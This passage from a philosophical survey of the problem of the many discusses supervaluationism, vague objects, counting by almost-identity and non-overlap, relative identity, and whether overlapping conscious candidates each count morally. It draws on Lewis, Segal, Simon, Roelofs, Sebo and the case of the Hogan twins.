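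In *Maximality and Consciousness* (2003), Merricks replies that Sider has accepted the many conscious beings and renamed them. If many things wearing Merricks's shirt have a mental life that feels exactly like his, it doesn't help to call all but one of them "merely conscious*". He couldn't even tell by introspection whether he was the conscious one. Merricks thinks it would be more honest for Sider to say that our ordinary count of conscious beings is wrong.

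Sider may well be right about the English word "person", but that doesn't tell us how many beings in the chair feel a headache. Merricks can say that there really is only one, but he has to give up the idea that microphysics could be complete, which is a major concession. Moran, in *Living without microphysical supervenience*, finds Merricks's argument plausible but warns that it may make some differences in consciousness brute and inexplicable.

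### When the candidates are conscious

Segal argues that even if supervaluationism works for trees, it fails for conscious beings. He gives three objections, any one of which would be enough to establish this if it succeeded.

His objection from sharpness is that supervaluationists need every candidate to be a borderline case, and consciousness seems to have none. Besides the all-or-nothing intuition discussed earlier, he cites a test from Jonathan Simon. In every genuine borderline case, Simon argues, people who understand the word can explain what makes the case borderline. We can say how much hair a borderline bald man has and where, but nobody could give such an explanation for a borderline case of consciousness. Segal adds that vague words allow comparison. One man can be balder than another, but it can't be more or less a fact that it is like something to be you.

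Segal objects that even if "conscious" is vague, its meaning doesn't prevent two things that overlap almost entirely from both being conscious. The meaning of "person" may forbid us to count two such things as persons, but "conscious" is like "blue" or "bald", and a wall and all of the wall but one chip can both be blue. Weatherson's proposal is the best available answer, since it doesn't rely on the meaning of "conscious". He considers the sentence "David Chalmers is conscious" and argues that the same ranking settles which candidate bears the philosopher's name and which one is conscious. This explains why the name and the adjective apply to the same candidate, but not why "conscious" applies to nothing else in the cluster. For that, Weatherson relies on the intuition that only one thing there is conscious, and the argument for mental manyism puts that intuition in doubt.

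It can be determinately true that Ann is a person without there being anything that is determinately a person, because "Ann" refers to different candidates on different precisifications. If "Ann" referred to the same candidate on every precisification, that candidate would determinately be a person. The objection from "I" relies on this point, since Segal, as we saw, holds that "I" in thought can refer only to the thinker. So if I am determinately conscious, there is something in my chair that is determinately conscious. The near-duplicates match it in everything that matters to consciousness, so they are determinately conscious too.

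To avoid all three objections, a supervaluationist has to say that consciousness is vague, that whether a thing is conscious depends partly on its surroundings, and that "I" can refer indeterminately. Some physicalists already accept the first claim or the third. They may find the second acceptable too, since any physical property they might identify with consciousness probably depends on a thing's surroundings. Segal names Geoffrey Hall and Eric Schwitzgebel as willing to accept counterintuitive results of this kind.

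Michael Tye argues that consciousness can be vague but has a precise core, which consists simply in there being something it is like to be the subject. Segal replies that he can restate his whole argument in terms of this core, or in terms of Sider's consciousness*, since beings with either property would have the same interests as you and me. His reply has no force against someone who denies that there is any such core.

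A supervaluationist who takes this harder line can say that there is determinately one vivid experience of tasting chocolate, and that it is indeterminate only which candidate has it. This is more believable than saying of each candidate that it is indeterminate whether it has a rich inner life or none. But it implies that it can be indeterminate who has an experience, and the taster, who is thinking "I am tasting this", will find that hard to believe of himself.

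### Could a person be a vague object?

The vagueness might lie in people themselves rather than in our words. Peter van Inwagen holds that a human being is a vague object, with some particles that are neither definitely parts of her nor definitely not. On his view, no collection of particles definitely composes Ann, so Segal's premise of precise composition is false.

Lewis doubts that he can conceive of a vague object. When he tries, he pictures many precise objects, or one with a secret edge, or something that fades out like a spot of light, and all of these are precise. He also argues that vague objects wouldn't remove the extra cats. If Tibbles is a vague cat, the 1,001 precise candidates are still on the mat, and they purr. A world where hairs came off all at once could contain precise cats, so being precise doesn't stop something from being a cat, and it is unclear how the presence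 of a vague cat could. So if Tibbles is vague, the mat seems to hold 1,002 cats.

A materialist might suggest that some law of nature makes only vague objects conscious. Segal argues that this can't work if the precise candidates also exist. Suppose you are a vague object and Me23 is one of the precise candidates. Nothing definitely distinguishes your parts from those of Me23, so it is indeterminate whether you are Me23. But if you definitely had some property that Me23 definitely lacked, the two of you would definitely be distinct. You are definitely conscious, so Me23 doesn't definitely lack consciousness. If consciousness has no borderline cases, Me23 is therefore definitely conscious, and so is every other precise candidate.

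Van Inwagen avoids this argument by denying that there are any precise people-shaped objects. Segal replies that van Inwagen can't say they definitely don't exist. It is not definitely false that a given collection of particles composes you, so it is not definitely false that it composes something. If one such collection composes something, all the others do, because one particle more or less can't make that difference. By the reasoning about Me23, it is then not definitely false that there are millions of conscious beings where you are. Segal thinks this is nearly as hard to accept as the claim that there are millions.

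Both arguments need the premise that consciousness is never borderline. Someone who rejects it can say that you are definitely conscious while the precise candidates are only borderline conscious. But saying that consciousness depends on surroundings doesn't help, because the principle about identity covers every ordinary property, including those that depend on what is nearby. Defenders of vague objects could also question that principle. Segal himself exempts properties that involve vagueness, such as being indeterminately identical to Me23, because otherwise an argument by Gareth Evans would show that identity is never indeterminate. Weatherson thinks Evans's argument succeeds and counts against vague objects altogether.

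Van Inwagen also allows parthood to come in degrees, so that a loose cell might be part of Ann to degree 0.7. Hudson objects that this increases the number of candidates, because we can now describe an object exactly like Ann except that the cell is part of it to degree 0.6, and another for every other degree. Van Inwagen answers that no such objects exist.

### Other ways to end up with one person

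If we may deny that the rivals exist, we could have done so at the start. Ned Markosian, a brutalist, holds that only one collection of particles in Ann's chair composes anything. He thinks brutalism also fits our intuitions about when things make up a larger object better than any general principle does. If he is right, the chair also contains only one conscious being, so Segal accepts that brutalism would solve the mental problem.

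Brutalism requires a huge number of inexplicable facts. Terence Horgan says that explanation may have to stop somewhere, but that it cannot credibly stop at separate facts about particular collections that follow no general principle. Brutalism also conflicts with the view, which Sider defends against Merricks, that atoms exactly alike and arranged alike cannot differ in whether they compose anything. They would differ if Martha's atoms without those of her finger composed nothing, while matching atoms in a woman who has lost that finger composed a person.

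E. J. Lowe and Mark Johnston accept that every collection composes something, but deny that any of these fusions is a person. A person is constituted by particles without being identical to them, since she can survive losing some of them and a fusion can't. Lewis objects that this only replaces 1,001 cats with 1,001 cat-constituters, and that the constituters are so like cats in size, shape and movement that they should count as cats too. Lowe replies that we have no everyday opinion about the number of cat-constituters, so a large number isn't surprising. He adds that being a cat may depend on a thing's history and on what it belongs to.

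Lowe's reply is reasonable for cats, but for persons it has the same weakness as maximality. Each constituter contains a working brain, and if consciousness depends only on what a thing is like in itself, each of them is conscious even if none is a person. The view also needs to explain why Ann's many constituters don't each constitute a different person. Johnston seems to rely on an unstated limit here. Jones's version answers this by holding that many portions of matter can constitute a single object at once, much as two different groups of people can both surround the same building. He thinks the puzzle arises because philosophers explain ordinary objects by their parts, when they should begin with how objects persist and change.

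Hudson's own solution makes parthood relative to a region of space and time. It builds on the more familiar idea that parthood is relative to a time. If Tibbles loses her tail in an accident on Monday, the tail is part of her in the morning but not in the afternoon, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is part of her without mentioning a time.

The cloud with two borderline droplets has four candidates. Hudson replaces the two that contain just one of the droplets with a single object that exactly fills two different regions. It has the first droplet as a part at one region and the second droplet at the other, but it has no parts at the two regions taken together. The three remaining candidates are nested, each a part of the next larger one, so if no cloud can be part of another, at most one of them is a cloud.

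The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two doubts about this proposal. If we may assume that no cloud is part of another, we might just as well assume that no two clouds overlap almost entirely, without revising our account of parthood. It is also unclear why there isn't an ordinary object that consists of the core and the first droplet and fills only that one region. If such objects exist alongside Hudson's, there are five candidates instead of four.

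## Can many overlapping candidates count as almost one?

Lewis has another reply to the puzzle, which grants that every candidate in the sky is a cloud and every candidate in Ann's chair is a person. Whether we should then say there are many depends on how we count. Lewis thinks that in most conversations we count things as one if they share nearly all their parts, a relation he calls almost-identity.

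### Counting without identity

Logicians standardly take "There is one cloud in the sky" to mean that there is a cloud in the sky and every cloud in the sky is identical to it. If all the candidates are clouds, this is false. Lewis weakens "identical" to "almost identical." Any of the candidates makes the weakened statement true, because it shares nearly all its droplets with each of the others. So "there is one cloud" is close enough to the truth for most purposes.

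Lewis thinks we often count this way elsewhere, which makes the move less suspicious. Suppose a man who has trouble walking asks how many roads he must cross to reach his destination. The Chester A. Arthur Parkway and Route 137 both lie in his way, but they merge for a short stretch and he can cross there. The right answer is one, because the two are the same road along his path, which is all he asked about. They are still not identical, since they separate again.

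Lewis also describes a square with both diagonals drawn. If someone asks how many triangles it contains, you may well answer four. A pedant will object that each diagonal also divides the square into two large triangles, which makes eight in all. Lewis defends your answer, because you meant that there are four triangles that don't overlap one another, and that every triangle in the figure overlaps at least one of those four.

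Everyday counting departs from identity in other ways too. In *Counting Partial Objects*, Aglaia von Götz imagines two oranges on a table. Someone eats half of one and puts the rest back, so there are now one and a half oranges. Counting by identity gives two if the remaining half is an orange and one if it isn't, and both answers are wrong. The example shows that the logicians' formula doesn't capture everyday counting in general, but not that we count overlapping things as one, so Lewis still needs the examples of the roads and the triangles.

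### A scale from separate to identical

Lewis thinks that almost-identity is closely related to identity. He borrows from D. M. Armstrong the idea that identity is one end of a scale, with things that have no part in common at the other end. Armstrong calls things that fall in between partially identical, such as two terraced houses that share a wall, or Australia and New South Wales. Lewis adds that conjoined twins who share only a finger are almost completely separate, whereas any two of the candidates on the mat are almost completely identical.

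Katherine Hawley's *Almost Identical, Almost Innocent* (2018) argues that different measures of near-identity can rank the same objects differently. Suppose an object, Orlando, has both large and tiny things among its smallest parts. It shares all of these parts except one large one with Orla, and all except two tiny ones with Otis. By number of shared parts, Orlando is more nearly identical to Orla. But Orlando and Otis fill almost exactly the same space, and anyone looking at the three would pair those two.

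Someone who counts by almost-identity has to choose a way of measuring overlap as well as a threshold. Choosing a measure is harder for persons, because some parts of a person matter much more than others. If we measure by weight, two candidates that differ by an ounce of fat overlap less than two that differ by a gram of brain.

Almost-identity also doesn't guarantee that things share all their properties, as identity does. Lewis expects almost identical cats to be similar in size, shape, weight and purring, but he can't think of any important respect in which they are guaranteed to match exactly. Hawley points out that almost identical things may even differ in kind. All of a car except its right wing mirror is almost identical to the car, but it isn't a car if being a car is a maximal property in Sider's sense. So we can't infer that two candidates have the same mental life just because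 they are almost identical. If they do, it is because they share a working brain.

It is also unclear in what sense Lewis thinks "There is one cat on the mat" is acceptable. Hawley suggests that the sentence might always be false, though we may assert it when nobody cares about the difference. Or its truth might vary with the standards of the conversation, so that it is true over breakfast and false in a metaphysics seminar. She adds that neither option quite captures Lewis's talk of what is "almost true" or "true enough". If the matching sentence about Ann is always false, there are very many persons in her chair, and we round the number down when we say "one". If its truth varies, "one" is correct by everyday standards, but we still need to know whether those standards are right for the question we are asking.

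Hawley suggests that Lewis calls overlap a kind of identity to defend himself against the charge of believing in too many things. He could have said simply that we ignore small differences when we count. But he holds that any things whatever compose something, so he is committed to vastly more cat-like objects than most people are. If these objects are almost identical to the one cat that everybody accepts, each of them adds almost nothing. Hawley replies that this gives nobody a reason to accept the extra objects, since adding almost nothing is still worse than adding nothing. And if someone accepts each addition because it is tiny, the additions will eventually amount to a large one.

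### Almost identical, or just overlapping?

The triangles don't fit Lewis's reply. Each small triangle is half of a large one, so the two are far from identical, and counting by almost-identity gives eight. The answer of four depends on a different rule, that things count separately only if they share no parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a house that has solar panels. The house overlaps the city's electrical grid but is not almost identical to it.

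In *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many* (2014), Dan López de Sa argues that Lewis should have relied on his second reply alone, and treats the triangles as the better guide to how it works. On this approach, there is exactly one cloud if there is a cloud and no cloud is wholly separate from it. There are exactly two if there are two wholly separate clouds and no cloud is wholly separate from both.

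The table compares the rules, on the assumption that every candidate is a genuine cloud, house, mountain, triangle or route.

| Case | Everyday answer | By identity | By almost-identity | By non-overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud with a million candidates | one | a million | one | one |
| Fred's house, with or without the attached garage | one | two | two | one |
| Two peaks that may be one mountain or two | one or two, never three | three | three | one or two |
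| A square with both diagonals | usually four | eight | eight | two, three or four |
| Three quite different routes to work that begin and end alike | three | three | three | one |

Fred's house is Lewis's example of a case that almost-identity can't handle. The house without the garage may be much smaller and warmer than the house with it, so the two are not almost identical. But Fred doesn't own two houses. The mountain example comes from W. V. O. Quine. What looks like one mountain with two peaks turns out to have peaks that are only loosely connected. We might say that there is one mountain or that there are two, but nobody would count each peak as a mountain and then count the pair as a third. Counting by non-overlap gives the right answer in both cases.

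Counting overlapping things as one works badly for the routes. Whichever route you take from your house to your office, you probably leave by the same door, go down the same driveway and climb the same stairs at the other end. The routes overlap, so this rule counts them as one. Counting by almost-identity does better if the routes differ over a good part of the journey, but it also counts them as one if they differ only in how they cross one short stretch in the middle.

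Counting by non-overlap doesn't give a unique answer even for the triangles. The two large triangles on either side of one diagonal don't overlap, and every triangle in the figure overlaps at least one of them, so Lewis's formula is true for two as well as for four. It is also true for three, since we can replace one of the large triangles with its two halves. To get only four, we have to add that we want the largest number for which the formula holds.

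Lewis deals with Fred's house by going back to supervaluationism. "Fred's house" picks out one of the two candidates on each precisification, so Fred has one house. Lewis thinks he also needs supervaluationism because "The person in the chair includes the left cell" should be neither true nor false if that cell is loose. If we treat all the candidates as persons and replace identity with almost-identity, the sentence might mean that something almost identical to every person in the chair includes the cell, which is true. Or it might mean that something is almost identical to every person in the chair and all of those persons include the cell, which is false. Lewis sees no way to get an indeterminate answer except to say that we haven't decided between the two meanings, which brings supervaluationism back.

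López de Sa answers that this concerns which person we are talking about, not how many there are. Nothing in our use of the name "Ann" settles which candidate it stands for, and this can be true even if all the candidates are persons. So supervaluationism can explain why it is indeterminate whether Ann includes the cell, while some form of counting by overlap explains why we say there is one person in the chair. This seems right, so a supervaluationist about names doesn't have to accept the exclusion rule, which allowed only one candidate per cluster to be a person.

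### Why almost-identity does not chain

If A is identical to B, and B is identical to C, then A is identical to C. Lewis admits that almost-identity doesn't always work like this, because a long enough series of things, each almost identical to the next, can begin and end with things that have nothing in common. He hopes this doesn't happen among the actual cats on the mat, but says it isn't quite guaranteed.

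An invented example with 110 numbered units shows how the count can go wrong. Object A consists of units 1 to 100, B of units 6 to 105, and C of units 11 to 110. The overlap between two objects is the number of units they share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them.

| Pair | Shared units | Total units | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 95 | 105 | 0.905 |
| B and C | 95 | 105 | 0.905 |
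| A and C | 90 | 110 | 0.818 |

Suppose two objects are almost identical if they score at least 0.9. Then A is almost identical to B, and B to C, but A is not almost identical to C. On Lewis's analysis of "there is one", the count is one, because every object in the group is almost identical to B. But we can analyse "there are two" in the same style, to mean that some two objects are not almost identical to each other and every object in the group is almost identical to at least one of them. A and C meet that condition, so the count is also two.

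The count can also depend on the order in which we count. If we start with A, we treat B as already counted but have to count C separately, which makes two. If we start with B, we treat both A and C as already counted, which makes one. A different threshold would remove the ambiguity here, since all three objects count as one at 0.8 and as three at 0.95. But we have no basis for choosing a threshold, and Lewis thinks it sensible to leave the matter undecided.

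With more objects, the answers spread further apart. Suppose the row has twenty-one objects, each shifted by 5 units from the one before, so that the first consists of units 1 to 100 and the last of units 101 to 200. At a threshold of 0.9, only neighbours are almost identical. If we group two objects together whenever a chain of almost identical objects connects them, the count is one, even though the first and last objects share no units. If we extend Lewis's analysis to larger numbers, any answer from seven to eleven is correct. Counting by non-overlap gives one or two.

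We can still count Ann. If she has twenty loose skin cells, any two of her candidates differ by at most twenty cells out of trillions, so they are all almost identical to each other on any reasonable threshold. The difficulty arises when the candidates differ more, as when a cloud trails off into its neighbour. Almost-identity works best when the candidates are so similar that it doesn't matter which procedure we follow.

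### Counting by what things do

C. S. Sutton, in *Almost One, Overlap and Function* (2015), argues that how we count things depends on whether they overlap in function, not on whether they share parts, as Lewis thought. We would count seven houses in a terrace of seven, even though each shares walls with its neighbours. In a more extreme example, a builder obsessed with walls puts up two houses whose shared wall makes up 95 per cent of each. We would still count two, because each gives separate shelter. If each house has 100 units, 95 of them in the wall, the pair scores 0.905, the same as A and B. A rule that counts A and B as one because of that score would also count these houses as one.

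Sutton's proposal does well with the cases that troubled the other rules. Fred's house gives him the same shelter whether or not we include the garage, so he has one house. Three routes that differ only in the middle can still count as three if each crosses that stretch a different way, because you can use each separately. Sutton claims it as an advantage that his proposal covers a case Lewis thought his second reply couldn't.

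Applied to persons, the proposal would probably give the everyday answer. All the candidates in Ann's chair think with the same brain and act with the same limbs, so they hardly differ in what they do. But Sutton's rule only covers counting things by the jobs they do. A believer in mental manyism can accept that only one job is being done and still ask how many subjects are tasting Unger's chocolate.

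### Does the noun change its meaning?

David Liebesman locates the flexibility in words like "cloud" rather than in counting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he starts from the fact that we rarely use a noun for everything it could apply to. When we ask how many animals someone has at home, we don't usually mean to include the insects. Yves Klein's painting *Blue Monochrome* has one colour in it, as its title suggests, yet it contains both blue and ultramarine, which are different colours. We use "colour" in a way that excludes overlapping cases when we count the colours in the painting, but we include them when we say that every shade of a colour is a colour.

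On this view, all eight claims in the puzzle can be true. "There is at most one cloud in the sky" is true if "cloud" has a narrow meaning that excludes overlapping clouds, and "If one candidate is a cloud, so are the others" is true if it has a wide meaning that includes them. We get a contradiction only if we change the meaning halfway through the argument, which is easy to miss because both meanings are familiar.

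This view explains better than Lewis does why every step of the puzzle sounds right, and it doesn't need a special relation somewhere between identity and difference. But it allows two correct answers to "How many persons are in the chair?", one for each meaning of "person". A trustee who has to divide money among the persons in a room still has to know which meaning to use.

### Geach's relative identity

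Geach answered his own puzzle by saying that the 1,001 masses are one cat but many lumps of tissue. He too counted by a relation other than strict identity, but unlike Lewis, he denied that strict identity exists.

Lewis agrees that it sometimes matters which noun comes after "same". Monday's and Tuesday's copies of the Melbourne newspaper *The Age* are the same newspaper but different issues, while two copies of Monday's paper are the same issue but different copies. If you asked Lewis only whether the Monday and Tuesday copies were the same, he would hesitate, but he would know what to say once you added "newspaper" or "issue". He finds that adding "cat" or "lump of tissue" makes no such difference. He can call the candidates the same cat, since they differ so little, or different cats, since he knows how they differ, and he can say both things about the lumps too.

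He also thinks strict identity explains the newspaper case. Your two copies of Monday's paper are the same issue because both are copies of strictly one issue. The merged roads are the same for a stretch because that stretch of one is strictly identical to that stretch of the other. Geach never connects "same cat" to strict identity in this way, and he couldn't without giving up his denial that strict identity exists.

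The most common objection to Geach is that if two fusions of droplets are the same cloud, they should have the same properties, but one can include a droplet that the other lacks. Defenders of relative identity reply that things can be the same cloud without sharing all their properties. Many philosophers think this reply refutes the view. At the very least, its defenders have to say which properties carry over. We normally reason that if the woman who signed the lease is the same person as Ann, then Ann signed the lease, and we need to know when such reasoning is safe.

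### Many candidates that are together one

Evan Woods, in *Many, but One*, defends the everyday count as strictly correct. Woods assumes that many things can together be identical to one thing, as six one-acre plots are together identical to a six-acre field. The plots don't overlap, but Woods sees no reason to require this. For example, your top two-thirds and your bottom two-thirds are together identical to you. Likewise, the candidates on the mat are together identical to the cat, though only one of them is individually a cat.

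Woods holds that only one candidate is a cat, the fusion of them all, and therefore rejects the claim that if one of the candidates is a cat, each of them is a different cat. Woods thinks it is not arbitrary to favour the fusion over other candidates so like it, because only the fusion is identical to the many together.

One objection is that Woods assumes there is only one cat. Woods replies that this is legitimate, because the aim is to show how the ordinary count could be true, not to convince someone who doubts it. That is fair, but the argument also relies on the premise that the candidates together make up the same portion of reality as the cat. If the cat were one of the smaller candidates, that premise would be false, because the candidates together would include a hair that the cat lacked. So anyone who accepts the premise has already decided that the cat is the largest candidate.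 Sider also thinks it is, but Woods insists that size doesn't settle which candidate is the cat.

The view also has a drawback, which Woods accepts. If the cat is the fusion of all the candidates, then any hair that belongs to at least one candidate definitely belongs to the cat, however loose it is, so no hair is a borderline part of Tibbles. Applied to Ann, the view has the same weakness as maximality. The smaller candidates still exist and contain her brain, so there may be one person in the chair but many subjects of experience.

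### Can't we just count strictly?

Hudson raises an objection to Lewis that also applies to López de Sa. We may often count by almost-identity, but we can also count by identity, and when we do, there still seems to be one cloud, not millions. If our ordinary opinion that there is one cloud were only an approximation, we would expect to give it up once we counted strictly, just as someone who says it is three o'clock will admit, when pressed, that it is two minutes past.

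The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers two replies on Lewis's behalf. The first is that "there is only one cloud" sounds right almost all the time, for reasons Lewis has already explained, and the habit of accepting it might carry over into the rare cases where we count strictly. The second, bolder reply is that Lewis's theory gives the right result even when we count strictly. We hardly ever do so except when discussing metaphysics, and in that setting the argument that there are millions of clouds has some pull. López de Sa similarly argues that if nearly identical cats count as one only because their differences don't usually matter, we should expect the answer to change in a conversation about those differences.

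These replies are fairly convincing for clouds, since only philosophers have a reason to care about the strict number. They are less convincing for persons. Segal thinks that we understand "many" strictly when lives are at stake, and a doctor choosing which patients to save has a practical reason to care about the number. Someone who wants to round the persons in Ann's chair down to one in that setting has to show that the differences between them don't matter there either, which depends on whether each of them has interests of its own.

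## If every candidate has a mind, does each one count morally?

In *The Hard Problem of the Many* (2017), Jonathan Simon argues on moral grounds that a surplus of experiencers is much harder to accept than a surplus of clouds. His argument uses a principle he calls Hedonic Beneficence. Under this principle, if we can relieve the pain of either a smaller or a larger number of experiencers equally well, we ought to help the larger number, other things being equal.

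A nurse who can ease either one patient's pain or two patients' pain would readily accept that, other things being equal, we should help more conscious beings rather than fewer. But larger people have vastly more candidates than smaller ones. Cutter notes that if every candidate is conscious, this principle implies that we should help a large person over a small person in equal pain. On the same assumption, Segal concludes that a spare kidney should go to the recipient with the greater surface area, because that saves more conscious beings.

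Counting every candidate would strongly favour larger patients. Suppose one patient has 1,000 loose skin cells and another, with 10 per cent more skin, has 1,100. The extra hundred cells multiply the number of candidates by 2 to the power 100, or about 10³⁰. A surgeon who counted every candidate would choose the larger patient even if the operation had a 1 per cent chance of saving him and a 99 per cent chance of saving the smaller one. She would also have to save him instead of eight billion people with 1,000 loose cells each.

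Cutter accepts that simple comparisons would not change if everyone contained the same number of minds, but does not accept this for moral rules that have thresholds. If the only conscious beings in your chair were you and your brain, for example, relieving two people instead of one would mean relieving four beings instead of two, and would still be better. An example of a rule with a threshold is the common view that you may refuse to undergo torture to save two strangers from it, but might have to agree if a million strangers were at risk.

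Suppose that Ann can save two strangers in this way, and that everyone's cluster holds 1,048,576 conscious candidates, as Ann's does with twenty loose cells. If she refuses, 2,097,152 beings suffer torture. If she agrees, 1,048,576 do, and only one of them is the candidate making the decision. The others in her chair are separate beings, so her right to favour herself doesn't cover them. Agreeing would reduce the number of victims by more than a million, and a stake of that kind was supposed to override her right to refuse.

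Mental manyism would also affect how we weigh private risks. Segal considers the decision to donate a kidney, which means accepting some discomfort and a small chance of death. If mental manyism is true, millions of others would automatically suffer the same discomfort and run the same risk. He admits that a successful transplant would also save millions of recipients, but he doesn't think this makes the result any more believable. Deciding to bungee jump would be as serious as deciding for millions of others, who would share the thrill and die with you if the cord snapped.

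Segal and Cutter treat these results as evidence that there aren't many conscious beings where you are. Simon thinks the results may favour property dualism, the view that conscious properties do not reduce to physical ones. One might object that this reasons backwards, from morality to metaphysics. We learn whether recycling helps the environment by studying the environment, not by arguing that it must help because we ought to recycle. Cutter, who makes this comparison, agrees that such arguments are often bad but thinks a sufficiently basic moral belief can count against a metaphysical theory that clashes with it. The belief that large people don't deserve treatment ahead of small ones is surely basic enough. But it clashes with mental manyism only if we also believe that the strict number of sufferers matters, and defenders of mental manyism can question that belief instead.

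The strict number might also be useless because it might be infinite. In *The problem of the many minds*, Monton and Goldberg (2006) argue from what they consider reasonable premises that every working brain has infinitely many minds. They assume that mental properties depend on brain properties, that particles have some size, and that each particle consists of as many point-sized bits as there are points on a line. If a brain would work just as well without one of those points, the brain minus that point also has a mind, and there are infinitely many such points.

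On this view a large patient has no more minds than a small one, so Simon's preference for larger patients disappears. But two patients together also have no more minds than one, so a doctor who counted minds would have no reason to save both rather than one. Javier-Castellanos (2023) notes in *Should the Number of Overlapping Experiencers Count?* that the infinite count may remove the problem of the extra sufferers but leads to this sort of paralysis.

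### Roelofs's defence of many minds

Roelofs (2024), in *No Such Thing as Too Many Minds*, argues that many overlapping minds are no more of a problem than many overlapping physical objects. Roelofs concludes that we can't reject a theory merely because it implies that each of us contains many minds, without claiming that we do. Roelofs considers metaphysical, phenomenological and moral reasons for treating minds as a special case, and argues that all of them fail.

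One metaphysical worry is that two subjects can't have the very same experience. Two strangers with indistinguishable headaches have two separate experiences of the same kind. It is harder to say whether one particular headache, an event in a certain brain at a certain time, could belong to more than one subject. Cutter describes a view on which it couldn't, because whose experience it is partly determines which experience it is. Different subjects would then always have different experiences, however much of their brains they shared.

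Roelofs denies that an experience's subjects are intrinsic to it. This is compatible with the idea that being conscious depends only on what a subject is like in itself, because my experiences can be in me without my being in each of them. Similarly, in Lewis's example of merged roads, the shared stretch is part of each road, but you couldn't tell from that stretch alone how many roads run along it.

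If several subjects can share one experience, that also answers the worry about what it would be like to be one of a crowd. Unger thought it absurd that billions of chocolate-tasters in one chair should each believe he is alone. If each had a separate taste, he would be oddly unaware of what was going on in his own head. But if they all share a single taste, there is only one taste to notice, and it is equally sweet however many beings share it. Each taster is wrong only about how many beings are enjoying the chocolate, and its flavour gives no evidence about that.

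Segal reports that Roelofs answers Simon's moral worry by reinterpreting Hedonic Beneficence. On this reading, we ought to relieve more experiencers, where experiencers are counted by almost-identity. Ann and Ben then count as two, whatever the state of their skin. According to Roelofs, everyday morality doesn't settle whether to count strictly or by almost-identity, because we ordinarily assume that both give the same number.

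Roelofs supports this by considering where our moral beliefs come from. If each of us is a cluster of overlapping subjects, then so is everyone we have comforted, hurt or made a promise to. Our sense that two sufferers matter more than one therefore grew out of dealings with clusters, and we should state it as a principle about clusters. On this account, Simon's surgeon takes a sound rule about the number of clusters and wrongly applies it to the number of subjects within a cluster.

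### Should we count sufferers strictly?

Segal doesn't see why beneficence should count by almost-identity. He says he doesn't derive strict counting from everyday morality, so it doesn't matter to him that everyday morality doesn't address how to count. He finds strict counting overwhelmingly plausible as soon as someone raises the question. In his view, every conscious subject has her own interests, and we have to take all of them into account.

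The cases that make this natural to believe all involve subjects who don't overlap. If two strangers in adjoining beds have indistinguishable headaches, it would clearly be wrong to treat only one of them on the grounds that they are so alike. But we can't infer from their case how to count subjects who do overlap. When subjects overlap almost completely, we also have a strong conviction that Ben's headache matters no more than Ann's.

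If mental manyism is true, we have to give up either that conviction or strict counting. Segal would rather give up mental manyism, which is reasonable if he has other grounds for doubting it. But Roelofs is describing what we should do if mental manyism is true, and in that case it is hard to see why we should be more certain of strict counting than of the judgement that a loose skin cell can't double the importance of a headache. So Segal's confidence in strict counting doesn't defeat the reply, though it may explain why so few people are comfortable with it.

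The reply does not explain why almost-identity should matter morally. The strangers in adjoining beds show that two sufferers do not count as one just because they are alike, so if almost-identity matters, it must be because almost identical subjects share their parts. The most promising explanation of why sharing parts would matter is that the subjects then share the suffering itself. Suppose Ann steps on a set of scales. Each of her million candidates weighs 60 kilograms, but the scales show 60 kilograms and not 60 million, because the candidates consist of the same matter and it presses down only once. If the badness of her headache lies in an event in her brain, and every candidate shares that event, then perhaps the headache's badness also counts only once.

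Segal could answer that pain isn't like weight, because pain is bad for someone. If Ann's headache is bad for a million beings, sharing it doesn't make it less bad for any of them. The disagreement is now about the value of a shared experience rather than the number of sufferers.

### One pain with two subjects

Sebo (2022), in *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, asks whether a single unit of pleasure that two minds can access and benefit from should count as one unit or two in the total. Subject-counting gives two, because it values a shared experience once for each subject who has it. State-counting gives one, because it values the experience only once.

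Sebo's talk describes a joint project with Roelofs, developed in a 2024 paper. In the talk he favours counting the shared pleasure once, while watching for what he calls amplification. If each mind is also delighted to be having the pleasure, each may have further good states that the other doesn't share, and we should add those. He also mentions that connecting two minds might instead use up capacity that could have gone into pleasure.

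State-counting adds up separate pains rather than considering only the worst one. Javier-Castellanos measures pain in an imaginary unit, the "dolor". If we can relieve either one pain of 30 dolors or two separate pains of 20, anyone who cares about the quantity of pain should relieve the two, because they total 40. State-counters and subject-counters agree about this, and disagree only when more than one subject has the same particular pain.

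Roelofs and Sebo describe two cases in which our intuitions favour different ways of counting. In the first, they suppose that mental manyism is true and that someone hits a large person and a small person on the hand with a hammer. Many more subjects feel the blow to the large person, but the two blows seem about equally bad. This favours state-counting. In the second, you and a friend share the sensations from your left hand and nothing else, and someone hits that hand. There is only one pain, because it occurs in a region that belongs equally to both brains, but you are both in agony. This seems about as bad as hitting two unconnected people, which favours subject-counting.

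Suppose the friends' shared pain is 10 units bad for each of them, and two strangers each have a separate pain that is 6 units bad. A doctor can treat either the friends or the strangers. If she counts subjects, the friends' suffering totals 20 units and the strangers' 12, so she treats the friends. If she counts states, and all the badness of the friends' pain lies in the one state they share, their suffering totals 10, so she treats the strangers and leaves two people in severe pain to help two in moderate pain. That is unfair to the friends, who would have been treated first if the device linking them had been switched off.

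Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head, may be a real case of this kind. A bridge of tissue connects their thalamuses, the parts of the brain that relay most sensory signals. According to Sebo, they can switch between joint and separate control of some of their limbs, and they report that they can see through each other's eyes and think each other's thoughts. Susan Dominus reported in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2011 that Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana doesn't. Their family discovered this when Tatiana tried to scrape ketchup off her own tongue when she wasn't eating any.

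We can't be sure that the twins share any particular experience. When Krista eats ketchup, each twin might have her own matching taste experience, which Roelofs and Sebo call telepathy to distinguish it from real sharing. In *A case of shared consciousness*, Cochrane (2020) thinks the twins seem to show that distinct subjects can share an experience, but he concedes that practical empirical methods can't directly settle the question.

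Whichever is right, hardly anyone would say that a pain both twins feel is the pain of only one person. Counting by almost-identity also gives two people, because the brains of actual conjoined twins overlap only slightly, if at all. Javier-Castellanos discusses the twins while arguing against the view that a shared pain gives us no more reason to act than an unshared one. His main target is a view about people who will later divide in two, but the twins are a problem for state-counting in general.

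Almost-identity therefore handles the twins and Ann's candidates well, but it helps little with cases in between. Suppose an improved device let the two friends gradually share more of their brains. At some threshold they would become almost identical, and the badness of a 10-unit pain would drop at once from 20 units to 10. It's hard to believe that sharing one more neuron could halve the importance of their pain.

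### Value in a whole mental life

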